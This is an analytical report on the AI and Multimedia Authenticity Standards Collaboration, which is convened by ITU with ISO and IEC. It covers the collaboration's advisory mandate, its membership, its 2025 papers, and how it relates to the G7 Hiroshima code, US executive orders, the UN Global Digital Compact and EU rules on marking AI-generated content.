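# The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration's place in international AI governance

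## What the collaboration is and what authority it has

The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) is an international forum on technical standards for showing where images, video, audio and text come from, and whether artificial intelligence made or altered them. Three international standards bodies lead it: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is the United Nations agency for digital technologies; the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards cover most fields of industry; and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which deals with electrical and electronic technology. ITU convened AMAS in 2024, after a workshop at its AI for Good summit that May. AMAS maps existing standards, looks for gaps in them and advises governments on how to use them, but it does not issue its own standards.

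Governments took up the same subject at about the same time. The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers (the Hiroshima code) in October 2023, US presidents issued executive orders on AI, and UN member states adopted the non-binding Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act goes further by legally requiring AI-generated content to be marked and deepfakes (realistic fakes of people or events) to be disclosed.

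A law can require a mark, but someone still has to specify one that other companies' software can read. If an image generator hides a pattern in its pictures, a social network that wants to label those pictures for its users needs software that can detect the pattern. If twenty companies each devise their own pattern and keep it secret, the network needs twenty detectors, and presumably twenty contracts to get them. A technical standard avoids this by giving everyone the same description of the mark. ITU gave much the same reason for setting up AMAS in its report on the founding workshop: governments were already working on rules about deepfakes, and those rules would need technical standards to support them.

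### Provenance, signatures and watermarks

Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content, including which camera or program made it and when. The Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, a bilingual edition of a paper that AMAS released in 2025, defines it in nearly those terms. A provenance record does not show whether a picture is misleading, because a real camera can photograph a staged scene and the record will still be accurate. Nor does a record alone prove that the details in it are true, since anybody can type a false date into a file.

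Signed metadata makes the assertion harder to fake. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the date or the name of the software. The program that makes an image computes a short numerical fingerprint of the image and its metadata, then uses a secret key to sign that fingerprint. Other software can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody later changes a pixel or a word of the metadata, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. The best-known specification for this is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium that Adobe and Microsoft helped to found. Signing makes changes detectable but doesn't stop people from removing the metadata altogether. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the signed metadata. Its absence proves little, because many genuine photographs never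 had any.

A watermark is part of the content, so it is more likely than a signed record to survive a screenshot. In an image, the generator changes many pixel values by amounts too small to see, and a detector that has the pattern tests whether it appears more strongly than chance would explain. In text, the generator can favour certain words according to a secret rule, and the detector counts them. Heavy editing or paraphrasing can remove the signal, detectors sometimes flag content that has no watermark, and a watermark holds far less information than a signed record. Standardising a watermark also involves a trade-off, because the details that let outsiders detect it can help others erase or forge it.

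The non-profit Partnership on AI concluded in *Advancing transparency of AI generated media in the EU Code of Practice* that no single method is perfectly robust and that methods work better in combination. For example, a watermark can carry an identifier that software uses to find the signed record after someone has stripped that record from the file. This works only if the company writing the identifier and the company reading it use the same format, and the two may never have dealt with each other.

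### What AMAS may do

ITU's founding document for the collaboration, *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, sets four objectives: to give standards organisations a global forum for discussing the subject, to map the technical standards (for watermarking, provenance and deepfake detection, among other things), to identify where new standards are needed, and to support governments' policies and regulation. Only the last objective gives AMAS a role in AI governance, since the other three concern the coordination of technical work.

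AMAS divides its work among three "pillars". The technical pillar does the mapping, assesses how ready each standard is and how widely industry has adopted it, sends comments to the developers, and suggests where two bodies might work together. The communication pillar runs workshops and newsletters and arranges for AMAS to appear at events such as the G20. The policy pillar meets governments to discuss how their policies and the standards fit together, and shares what one country has learned with others. Another of its tasks is to "advocate for the adoption and implementation of standards in policy frameworks". AMAS is therefore not quite a neutral adviser. Its advice may well be good, but governments should know that it comes from a group of standards writers whose job includes persuading them to use standards.

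AMAS decides by consensus. Its management consists of representatives of ITU, ISO, IEC, C2PA, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which writes the internet's protocols) and JPEG (the committee behind the image format), plus a chair and at least three vice-chairs. The representatives elect the chair and vice-chairs for renewable two-year terms. ITU's standardization bureau provides the secretariat for the first year, after which the job rotates annually among ITU, ISO and IEC. The management can revise the terms of reference or close AMAS, again by consensus. Governments have no seat in the management, and the terms of reference mention them as recipients of information and advice.

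### Who takes part

Participation is formally open to representatives of standards bodies and industry consortia, and other interested organisations may appoint liaison officers. In practice, a wider range of organisations takes part. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* lists Microsoft, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the technology companies DataTrails and Deep Media, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Tech.eu's *Geneva sets standards for trust in the age of AI* (2025) adds the stock-image company Shutterstock, the Swiss university EPFL and Germany's Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, AMAS chair Alessandra Sala, who works for Shutterstock, also counts policymakers and researchers among those involved.

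The membership is an unusual mix, and having CAICT and WITNESS in the same forum probably has some value in itself. CAICT is a research institute under China's industry ministry, and one of its directors belongs to the leadership team. But the terms of reference, which give all participants equal status in the technical work, do not require them to adopt any standard afterwards. CAICT's participation therefore does not mean that Beijing has agreed to anything, nor does Microsoft's mean that the company will mark its products' output in a particular way.

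The leadership team matters more than the membership list. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, the forum's home page, lists an ISO official as head of the policy pillar and an IEC official as head of the communication pillar. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi of EPFL lead the technical pillar together. Ebrahimi also heads the JPEG committee, which develops JPEG Trust, one of the families of standards on the AMAS map. Adobe is a founder of C2PA, whose specification is also on the map. The people assessing these standards therefore include some who helped write them. They know the field better than almost anyone, but one would not choose them to give an independent verdict on whether Content Credentials works.

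### The powers it lacks

The terms of reference give AMAS only an advisory role. Its meetings "determine by consensus any action needed to advise". The terms contain no procedure for approving a standard, no scheme for testing or certifying products, and no way to oblige a company or a state to do anything.

Even the advice has limited standing. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 technical paper, as reproduced by the Japanese Standards Association, the secretariats of IEC, ISO and ITU prepared the text, and its views do not necessarily represent those of the three organisations' members. The paper did not go through any of their approval procedures, and the disclaimer says it should not be taken for an official standard. A government that cites an AMAS paper is therefore citing informed staff and outside experts, not a position that ISO's national members or ITU's member states have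 agreed on.

Other bodies write the standards. C2PA maintains Content Credentials, and an ISO committee was working in 2025 on an ISO standard of the same name. A joint committee of ISO and IEC produces JPEG Trust. ITU has its own effort in its multimedia study group, where *SG21 ad hoc group on coded multimedia authenticity (AHG-MMA) Terms of reference* (2025) gave a small group the task of preparing a new "question", ITU's word for a standing topic of study, on the authenticity of coded multimedia. If AMAS finds a gap, it can point it out to one of these bodies and hope that somebody fills it. Somebody may, since many of the same people take part in both AMAS and these bodies, but AMAS loses that influence when those people leave.

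### ITU's authority, and how far it stretches

Much of AMAS's weight in discussions of AI governance comes from its connection to the United Nations, which is only through ITU. ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. It has some hard law. Its Constitution is a treaty, and Article 4 makes ITU's Administrative Regulations, which govern the use of telecommunications, binding on every member state.

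ITU calls its technical standards Recommendations, and over 6,000 are in force. ITU explains that they are non-mandatory until a country adopts them in its national laws. Companies generally follow them anyway, which ITU attributes to their quality and to their role in letting networks interconnect. The second reason may not apply to marks on AI content. A telephone company that ignores the relevant Recommendation risks being unable to connect calls, which its customers would quickly notice. An AI company's product works just as well if the company ignores a watermarking standard, and the people affected are those who cannot tell where a picture came from. A standard for AI marks therefore probably needs more support from the law than one for telephone networks.

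It is also unclear whether ITU's members ever asked it to work on deepfakes. When AMAS began, the main text was ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022). Member states adopted it in Bucharest at the plenipotentiary conference, ITU's highest decision-making body, which meets every four years. The resolution tells ITU to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) "within its mandate and core competencies". It directs the Secretary-General to concentrate on telecommunications that can support AI and on AI that makes telecommunications more efficient. It does not mention deepfakes, watermarks or provenance.

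In October 2024, some months after AMAS was founded, the assembly that oversees ITU's standards work met in New Delhi and adopted *Resolution 101* (2024). The resolution instructs the study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications, again "within their mandates". It refers to trustworthiness only in connection with AI's role in telecommunications. It praises several other ITU initiatives on AI but does not mention AMAS.

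This does not mean that ITU exceeded its powers. Both resolutions instruct its officials to look for opportunities to cooperate with other organisations, which easily covers a forum with ISO and IEC. ITU also has a series of Recommendations on audiovisual and multimedia systems, so it would be odd to hold that the authenticity of video lies outside its competence. But the mandate is general, so AMAS depends on how it is interpreted, and ITU's leadership interprets it broadly. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the ITU Council, lists the first AMAS papers among the achievements of cooperation with other standards organisations. The Council was invited to "note" the report, not to authorise anything.

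Some member states prefer a narrower reading. EU governments supported ITU's work on AI "within its mandate" and asked it not to duplicate other organisations' work (Council of the EU, *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026*, 2026). In November 2026, the Plenipotentiary Conference agreed to support the development of international AI standards (Gibson, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, 2026).

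ISO is an independent non-governmental organisation and IEC is a not-for-profit membership body, according to a World Standards Cooperation press release reprinted in Digital Forensics Magazine (2025). Neither is a UN agency, no treaty created them, and their members are national standards organisations, not states. ISO, IEC and ITU have worked together since 2001 in the World Standards Cooperation. ITU's *World Standards Cooperation* explains that the partnership exists to strengthen their voluntary standards systems, promote the use of their standards and avoid duplicated work. AMAS operates under this partnership, so it is not a UN body, though a UN agency convened it.

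### Kinds of instrument

A voluntary standard can gain legal force if a law requires companies to follow it. The EU also has harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow these, but those that do can gain a legal presumption of compliance. Appearing on an AMAS map does not give a standard either kind of legal effect.

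This is why it matters what sort of link connects AMAS to a given rule. The link is formal if the rule names AMAS or gives it a task. Often AMAS claims a link in its own papers and the government concerned has not confirmed it, and sometimes the two simply want the same thing. The rules and promises themselves also differ a great deal in force:

| Instrument | Example | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
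|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Content Credentials; an ITU Recommendation | A standards body | Nobody, unless a law or a contract requires it |
| Voluntary code | The Hiroshima code | Governments or a public authority | Nobody in law; companies that sign up make a public promise |
| UN compact | The Global Digital Compact | UN member states | No state in law; it is a political commitment |
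| Executive order | A US presidential order on AI | The US president | Federal agencies; companies only where existing law gives those agencies power over them |
| Binding law | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU | Companies and others that provide or use the AI systems it covers |

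## 2023 to mid-2024: government promises on watermarking and the founding of the collaboration

On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 endorsed the Hiroshima code, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Both texts included requests on marking AI-generated content but left others to work out what a mark should look like. No agreed international standard existed. C2PA had published its specification, but that was one consortium's design, and JPEG Trust was still unpublished seven months later.

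### What the G7 asked of AI companies

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions, which each country may implement in its own way. Action 7 calls for "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms, where technically feasible, such as watermarking", so that users can identify AI-generated content.

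The G7 said that provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not include any information about the user. Leaving out user information protects people such as satirists in countries that jail them, but it also means that the mark by itself is not much help in finding a fraudster.

Companies are also asked to try to build tools that let people check whether the company's own system made a given item. A separate checker for each company would satisfy this request, so someone with a suspicious video might have to try them all.

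The G7 addresses that problem in Action 10, which encourages companies to contribute to international technical standards, "including for watermarking", to use them where appropriate, and to work with standards bodies on authentication and provenance. The G7 particularly wants "interoperable" standards for distinguishing AI-generated content from other content, meaning that one company's software could read another's mark.

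This is close to the work that AMAS supports, and that shared aim is the link between the code and AMAS. The code does not name ITU, ISO, IEC or AMAS, which did not yet exist. It is addressed to companies, so it gave no standards body the job of coordinating the others. Adobe and Microsoft are doing roughly what Action 10 encourages when their engineers take part in AMAS, but they had been doing it in C2PA since 2021, two years before the G7 asked.

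### What companies have reported since

The G7 wanted to know whether anybody followed the code, so in 2024 it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, to develop a way of monitoring it. After a pilot that summer, the OECD launched a reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Organisations fill in a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

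By 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list held 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 of them published in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported in both years. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and accounted for ten of that year's reports, after none in 2025, so participation seems to depend quite a lot on which government asks organisations to report.

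When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). By 19 November, fewer than half of them had a new report on the list. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one.

No Chinese organisation appears on the list. Participants in the first round had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. AMAS has no such condition, and CAICT's presence gives it a connection to China that the G7's process lacks.

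The first reports on Action 7 were not very encouraging. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of 20 of them, found that most organisations told users about AI through their policies and product design. Larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials, but adoption remained limited about eighteen months after the G7 published the code. This partly reflects who reported, since the first group included telecommunications companies and a preparatory school, which have less reason to watermark images than the developer of an image generator does. The findings also describe early 2025, and practice may have changed since.

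Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports and found most responses high-level and difficult to verify. Most organisations did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans or pilots, and few gave numbers. The researchers partly blamed the questionnaire, in which many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company that watermarked the output of one product out of ten could truthfully answer yes to such a question about watermarking.

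The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is somewhat better. Companies tick boxes to show whether they use hidden marks, visible labels, detection tools or industry standards, so the answers can be counted. They can also explain whether they have tested their marks against removal. The OECD planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. The provenance questions give C2PA as an example of a standard but do not mention AMAS, so a company that takes part in AMAS has no obvious box to tick for it.

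Action 10 has been difficult to apply, especially for small businesses. Participants in a G7 workshop in July 2025 often named the corresponding guiding principle, on standards, as one of the three hardest of the eleven for small firms to apply. The workshop led to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, which recommends ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a Canadian standard on the ethical use of AI. The toolkit does not suggest AMAS, although a small firm that had to mark its content might want AMAS's map of the available standards. The G7's follow-up work has therefore not created a formal link with AMAS, despite their shared aim.

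### The US order and the UN resolution

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies instructions on synthetic content, meaning material that algorithms have generated or significantly altered, but did not require companies to mark it. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report on existing standards, tools and practices for authenticating content and tracking its provenance, and for labelling synthetic content (by watermarking, for example) and detecting it. The report also had to cover ways to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent.

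The Commerce Department was supposed to describe the available methods first, and the White House budget office would then tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they published. The order also asked the council that writes federal procurement rules to consider amending them to match this guidance. That might have been the order's most practical way to influence companies, since a firm that wants to sell software to the US government has a reason to meet its specifications.

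The work on synthetic content went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. NIST released a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, also known as AI 100-4, in April 2024 and the final version that November. The report reviewed watermarks, metadata and detection software and found no single solution. The value of each technique depended on what people used it for and how well they implemented it. NIST was surveying existing techniques and their weaknesses for one government, and AMAS would soon set out to do much the same internationally.

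The order also called for a plan to promote AI standards abroad, which NIST published in July 2024. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5) listed ways of showing the origin of digital content among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation. NIST had just catalogued the weaknesses of each method, but a standard can settle how software should read a watermark even if a determined person can still remove it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

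On 21 March 2024, between the order and the NIST plan, the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. The United States had led the drafting, and the resolution was adopted without a vote. In it, member states encouraged the development of internationally interoperable tools, standards or practices, including "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms". The same phrase appears in the G7's Action 7, and both texts give watermarking as the example.

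In less than five months, a request from the seven rich countries of the G7 had become one to which no UN member objected. Agreeing committed them to little, because the resolution is not binding and, like the G7's request, asks for marking only where it is technically feasible. The resolution came too early to give AMAS a task, since ITU's workshop was still ten weeks away.

### The workshop of 31 May 2024

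ITU held the workshop in Geneva during its AI for Good summit and described it in *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024). Sam Gregory of WITNESS, Helena Leurent of Consumers International and a lawyer from the World Intellectual Property Organization were among those discussing harms and legal questions. Researchers from Fraunhofer, EPFL, CAICT and China Mobile spoke about detection. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, C2PA's chair Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, and Hu Zhengkun of the Chinese AI company SenseTime presented ways to mark content. ISO and IEC each sent a deputy secretary-general to the closing session, which Alessandra Sala moderated. The list of speakers included no minister or regulator, which is a little surprising for an event that led to a forum for advising governments.

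ITU's account opens with a prediction by unnamed experts that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2025. Gregory, more cautiously, said that people had not yet seen very many deepfakes, but that checking a single item took so long that a large increase would overwhelm the checkers. He also pointed out that people can dismiss authentic footage as fake. A detector that flags fakes doesn't fully solve that problem, because someone who films a real event needs a way to show that the footage is real.

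The speakers found gaps in nearly every method. Detection software is trained on collections of real and fake material, and it often fails on fakes made with newer techniques. Li Wenyu of CAICT described several ways of measuring a detector's performance, which can give very different results. If 90 out of 100 test videos are genuine, a useless program that labels every video genuine will be right 90 per cent of the time. Another measure, the area under the curve, reflects how many fakes a detector catches and how many genuine videos it wrongly flags as its threshold changes. The same program would score only 0.5 on this measure, where 1 is perfect. Without agreed measures and test data, a buyer cannot tell whether one company's 95 per cent is better than another's 90. The workshop identified datasets and performance benchmarks as possible subjects for ITU standards.

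The main gap in watermarking was interoperability. For example, SenseTime's watermark, which Hu presented as a way to comply with China's rules on labelling AI content, used encryption algorithms and keys to protect the hidden information. An outsider without the right key or a detector from SenseTime presumably could not read it.

The participants concluded that Content Credentials would work only if they were available on all devices and platforms and the public knew about them. They favoured combining signed metadata and watermarks with a fingerprint that still matches after small changes to an image. Software computes the fingerprint from the image and looks it up in a database of provenance records. Nobody can strip out the fingerprint, because it isn't stored in the file. However, someone has to maintain the database, and other companies' software has to be able to find it.

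Leurent argued that consumers should not have to identify deepfakes themselves, because they would not have access to detection tools, and that AI-generated content should carry a clear label. Her objection also applies to the Hiroshima code. Action 7 relied mainly on marks and on tools that users could consult, and the G7 only encouraged visible labels as an additional measure. A person scrolling through a feed will not benefit from a hidden watermark unless the platform detects it and displays a notice.

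Panellists also wanted standards that would let copyright holders keep their works out of AI training data, a gap that had little to do with deepfakes. EU law already allowed copyright holders to opt out, but the mechanisms did not seem to work in practice.

### Which texts ITU gave as reasons

ITU's account covers the EU AI Act in more detail than any other law. The Council of the EU had given the Act its final approval ten days before the workshop. An annex summarises the Act's requirements for deepfakes, but not very precisely. For example, it describes the labelling of AI content as "mandatory/suggested", though Article 50 makes marking a legal duty. The annex also covers the EU's code of practice on disinformation and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. ITU mentions China's labelling rules only in connection with SenseTime.

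ITU's account does not mention the G7's Hiroshima code, Executive Order 14110 or the General Assembly's resolution. Omitting the resolution is the oddest of the three, since ITU is a UN agency and the General Assembly had adopted it only ten weeks earlier. ITU did write that governments were working on "policies, regulations, and codes of conduct", and may well have had the G7's code in mind. It also cited discussions at AI Governance Day, another event at the same summit, about the need for standards. ITU therefore gave government action in general as a reason for creating AMAS, but did not present AMAS as the response to any particular request from the G7, Washington or the General Assembly.

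In the closing session, the participants agreed to set up what became AMAS. They wanted it to look for gaps "where standards are needed to support related government actions", and they listed governments among those who could take part. The terms of reference later gave governments a smaller role, mainly as recipients of advice.

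## Late 2024 to 2025: the UN compact, the US change of course and the first papers

On 22 September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote, as an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The Compact covers internet access, data, online safety and AI, and two of its paragraphs are relevant to AMAS.

### What the Compact asks, and of whom

In paragraph 36(c), member states call on "digital technology companies and developers" to keep developing ways to counter harms from AI content, and to tell the public what they are doing. The measures include safeguards in model training, identification of AI-generated material, labelling, watermarking and authenticity certification. Euronews (2024) also read the passage as a call on technology companies, and noted that the Compact does not specify whether they should disclose their training data.

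Certification is new here. The G7's code and the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 had already asked for authentication and provenance mechanisms. A certificate normally also requires someone to check a product or file against an agreed standard. Member states did not settle who would check or which standard they would use.

Paragraph 58 calls on standards organisations to work together on "interoperable" AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights, but it does not mention watermarks or deepfakes. The Compact asks companies to mark their content and standards bodies to cooperate on AI in general. AMAS combines the two requests by having standards bodies cooperate on marking content, though the Compact does not specifically ask them to.

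### Does AMAS carry out the Compact?

Sala, AMAS's chair, wrote that the collaboration's work "helps realize the objectives of the Global Digital Compact" in *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity*, an article for the launch of the first AMAS papers in July 2025. ITU repeated the sentence almost word for word in its report on that year's AI for Good summit.

The claim is partly fair, because ISO, IEC and ITU are cooperating on AI standards, as member states ask in paragraph 58. But the three organisations agreed to set up AMAS almost four months before the Compact existed, so they cannot have done it in response. The Compact does not mention AMAS. It lists ITU among the UN agencies whose work on digital cooperation member states want to continue, but gives it no task on authenticity. Member states also invited companies and civil society groups to endorse the Compact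 and help implement it, so almost any organisation working on digital trust could make the same claim as Sala.

The Compact led to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution on how the two would work gave AMAS no role in either. The Assembly will review the Compact during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. It wants input from "all stakeholders" and named several, including the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the Internet Governance Forum and the bodies that coordinate follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society. ITU is one of those coordinating bodies, so it could bring AMAS's work to the review.

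AMAS's own policy paper does little to support the claim. *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025) lists relevant initiatives by the OECD, UNESCO and others but omits the Compact. If AMAS had seen the Compact as its mandate, the paper would probably have included it.

### Washington after January 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed Order 14179, directing officials to review agencies' actions under the old order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI. The White House argued that Biden's order had imposed unnecessary government control on AI companies.

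That argument is weak for synthetic content, since the order had not required any company to mark anything. Without the order, the plan for agencies to label their own content and the possible change to procurement rules lost their legal basis.

Some federal interest in provenance remained. Later that January, the National Security Agency joined Australian, British and Canadian cybersecurity agencies in publishing guidance that encouraged organisations to use Content Credentials. The agencies were worried about impersonation and fraud, which were problems under any administration.

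The new administration preferred to address deepfakes after they were published. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a requirement enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. The law can work without watermarks because victims know the images are fake, but it would not help a voter tell whether a speech was fabricated.

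The administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a short section on synthetic media that focuses on courts. The White House feared that fake evidence could deny justice to plaintiffs and defendants. It recommended that NIST consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark, and that the Justice Department look at rules of evidence for suspected deepfakes. Such a benchmark would fill one of the gaps that speakers identified at ITU's 2024 workshop. The plan does not ask AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

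Another section of the plan lists ITU with the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others as bodies that have proposed frameworks for governing AI. The White House complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct", or were influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American officials to argue harder inside these bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to assert central control over AI.

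Dozens of labour, consumer and civil rights groups answered with a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which accused the administration of letting technology companies write the rules. That dispute was about AI policy as a whole, and AMAS does not fit neatly on either side. It makes no rules and American companies have a large part in it, which should suit the White House, but it is also linked to the UN and has a Chinese state institute in its leadership. ITU was not among the 66 international organisations that Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026.

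### The order on state laws

With no federal requirement to mark AI content, the states became more important. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. They pointed out that such laws already protected people from deepfakes intended to mislead voters and consumers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

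Trump pursued a similar aim without Congress in an executive order of 11 December 2025. He argued that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Critics, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that only Congress could override state legislation, not a president by executive order.

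California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of large image, video and audio generators to embed hidden marks in their output and offer a free detection tool. In October 2025 the state postponed the Act's start to August 2026. It also required large platforms, from 2027, to look for provenance data that follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's specification would probably qualify.

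Under the December order, the Commerce Department was to look for state laws that force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. The order does not mention watermarks, but a company could argue that a compulsory watermark is such a disclosure. If the courts agreed, the United States would lose one of the few laws that require companies to use a standard on AMAS's map.

### The technical paper

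AMAS released its first two papers at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, and ITU counted them among the summit's key announcements. The technical paper maps standards in five clusters: content provenance, watermarking, trust and authenticity (ways to check that content is genuine and free of tampering), asset identifiers (unique codes for individual works) and rights declarations (statements of what others may do with a work, including whether they may train AI on it).

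The Japanese Standards Association's edition of the paper has 34 numbered entries, each with a short description. Most also give the standard's status and the kinds of media it covers. The list is useful for someone who has heard of Content Credentials and wants to know what else exists, but the number of entries makes the choice look wider than it is. Content Credentials appears twice, once as C2PA's published specification and once as the ISO version, which was still in progress. JPEG Trust has three entries, one for a part that its committee had only just begun. Another entry is a review of watermarking for medical images sent between hospitals, which is not a standard. There is also an entry for robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone.

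The watermarking cluster includes an IEEE draft for measuring how well watermarks survive editing, older tools for evaluating watermarks, and guidelines for implementing them. It also includes the third part of JPEG Trust, which was to be an overview of existing mechanisms. None of these appears to offer a common format that would let one company's detector read the hidden mark in another company's AI-generated image. A year earlier, the workshop had identified the lack of such a format as the main gap in watermarking.

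AMAS drew up the map partly to find gaps, yet the paper's conclusion is vague about them. It calls for harmonising overlapping standards without naming them, and for interoperable frameworks without suggesting who should write them. It does mention new watermarking techniques for synthetic media as a promising area. Buttle and Parokkil mapped the standards separately for the policy paper and got overlapping results, which they took as a sign of "strong cross-domain consensus". But two groups within the same collaboration would probably find many of the same standards anyway, so the overlap is not strong evidence of consensus.

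### The policy paper: prevent, detect, respond

The policy paper is for legislators and regulators. Like the technical paper, it carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the three organisations' members. Its main idea is to sort policies by whether they prevent harm from false content, detect it or respond to it. Buttle and Parokkil borrowed this scheme from privacy and cybersecurity. For each category, a table lists policy requirements, a method of meeting each one and the expected benefit. ITU reprinted the table in its summit report.

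One row under prevention has "traceability" as the requirement and "content provenance tools" as the method. The benefit is information about a file's origin and later changes, so that people can hold its maker to account. For example, an election commission that wants campaign videos to be traceable could choose Content Credentials from the paper's list of provenance standards, require each party to attach signed metadata to its videos, and tell newspapers how to check the signatures. A newspaper that received a clip supposedly from one of the parties could then see whether that party had signed it.

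The row does not cover what happens when a social network strips the metadata, or when someone outside the campaigns posts an unsigned fake. For those cases, the commission would need the rows on detection, where the authors warn of a "back and forth war" with people who try to evade detectors. The rows on response include penalties, procedures for disputing a claim about content, and "platform bans", meaning the regular removal of access to sites that often host infringing material. Blocking a whole site is drastic, but the table lists only its benefits, although the authors mention elsewhere that critics see Singapore's power to block false content as a threat to free speech.

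According to the preface, the paper provides a "regulatory options matrix" to help governments decide what to regulate, whether to make the rules mandatory, and how much effort to demand. The only matrix in the paper instead sorts standards by three levels of assurance (strong, medium and foundational) and uses colours to show which are essential and which are only advised. The same standards appear at every level. They include general ones on information security and AI bias, which may be good practice but cannot show whether a photograph is real. The matrix does not tell governments whether to make watermarks compulsory.

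The checklists are more practical. Regulators can use one to ask which content a rule covers, what the penalties are and whether anybody has the capacity to enforce it. Another, for people verifying a particular picture or video, suggests comparing the weather in it with records for that day, or checking whether the number plates match the country. A checklist for buyers of watermarking software comes with a list of eleven suppliers, but most of them sell products that protect films, broadcasts or confidential documents from copying. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the only product described there as a system for marking AI-generated content.

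The recommendations are cautious. Governments should take part in setting standards, adopt the prevent-detect-respond scheme and "consider" certification for systems that authenticate content. There is no recommendation that any government make marks compulsory.

Their best argument for using international standards comes from trade law. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, a technical rule that follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that required foreign AI companies to use its own watermark might face a complaint, and requiring an international watermark would be safer. They also argue that governments should give priority to "internationally agreed standards", which they say include those of ISO, IEC and ITU. AMAS's terms of reference call for this kind of advocacy.

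### A timeline that needed checking

The policy paper includes a timeline of fifteen ethical and legal frameworks, intended to show how rules on content labelling have developed. The Hiroshima code is there, and so is Biden's order, with no sign that Trump had revoked it six months earlier. Several other entries also had a different status from the one a reader might assume:

| Entry and year on the timeline | Status in July 2025 |
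|---|---|
| OECD recommendation on AI (2019) | Voluntary; revised in 2024 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice on disinformation (2022) | Became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act that month |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | In force, with a labelling duty |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 |
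| Hiroshima code (2023) | Voluntary; OECD reporting under way |
| Paris Charter on AI and Journalism (2023) | Voluntary principles for the press |
| Munich technology accord (2024) | Covered only the elections of 2024 |
| California Assembly Bill 3211 (2024) | Died in the state Senate in 2024 |
| UN resolution A/78/L.49 (2024) | Adopted in March 2024; not binding |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Open for signature, not yet in force |
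| Japan's AI guidelines for business (2024) | Voluntary |
| US COPIED Act (2024) | A bill that Congress had not passed |
| Singapore's framework for generative AI (2024) | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act (2024) | In force, but Article 50 did not yet apply |

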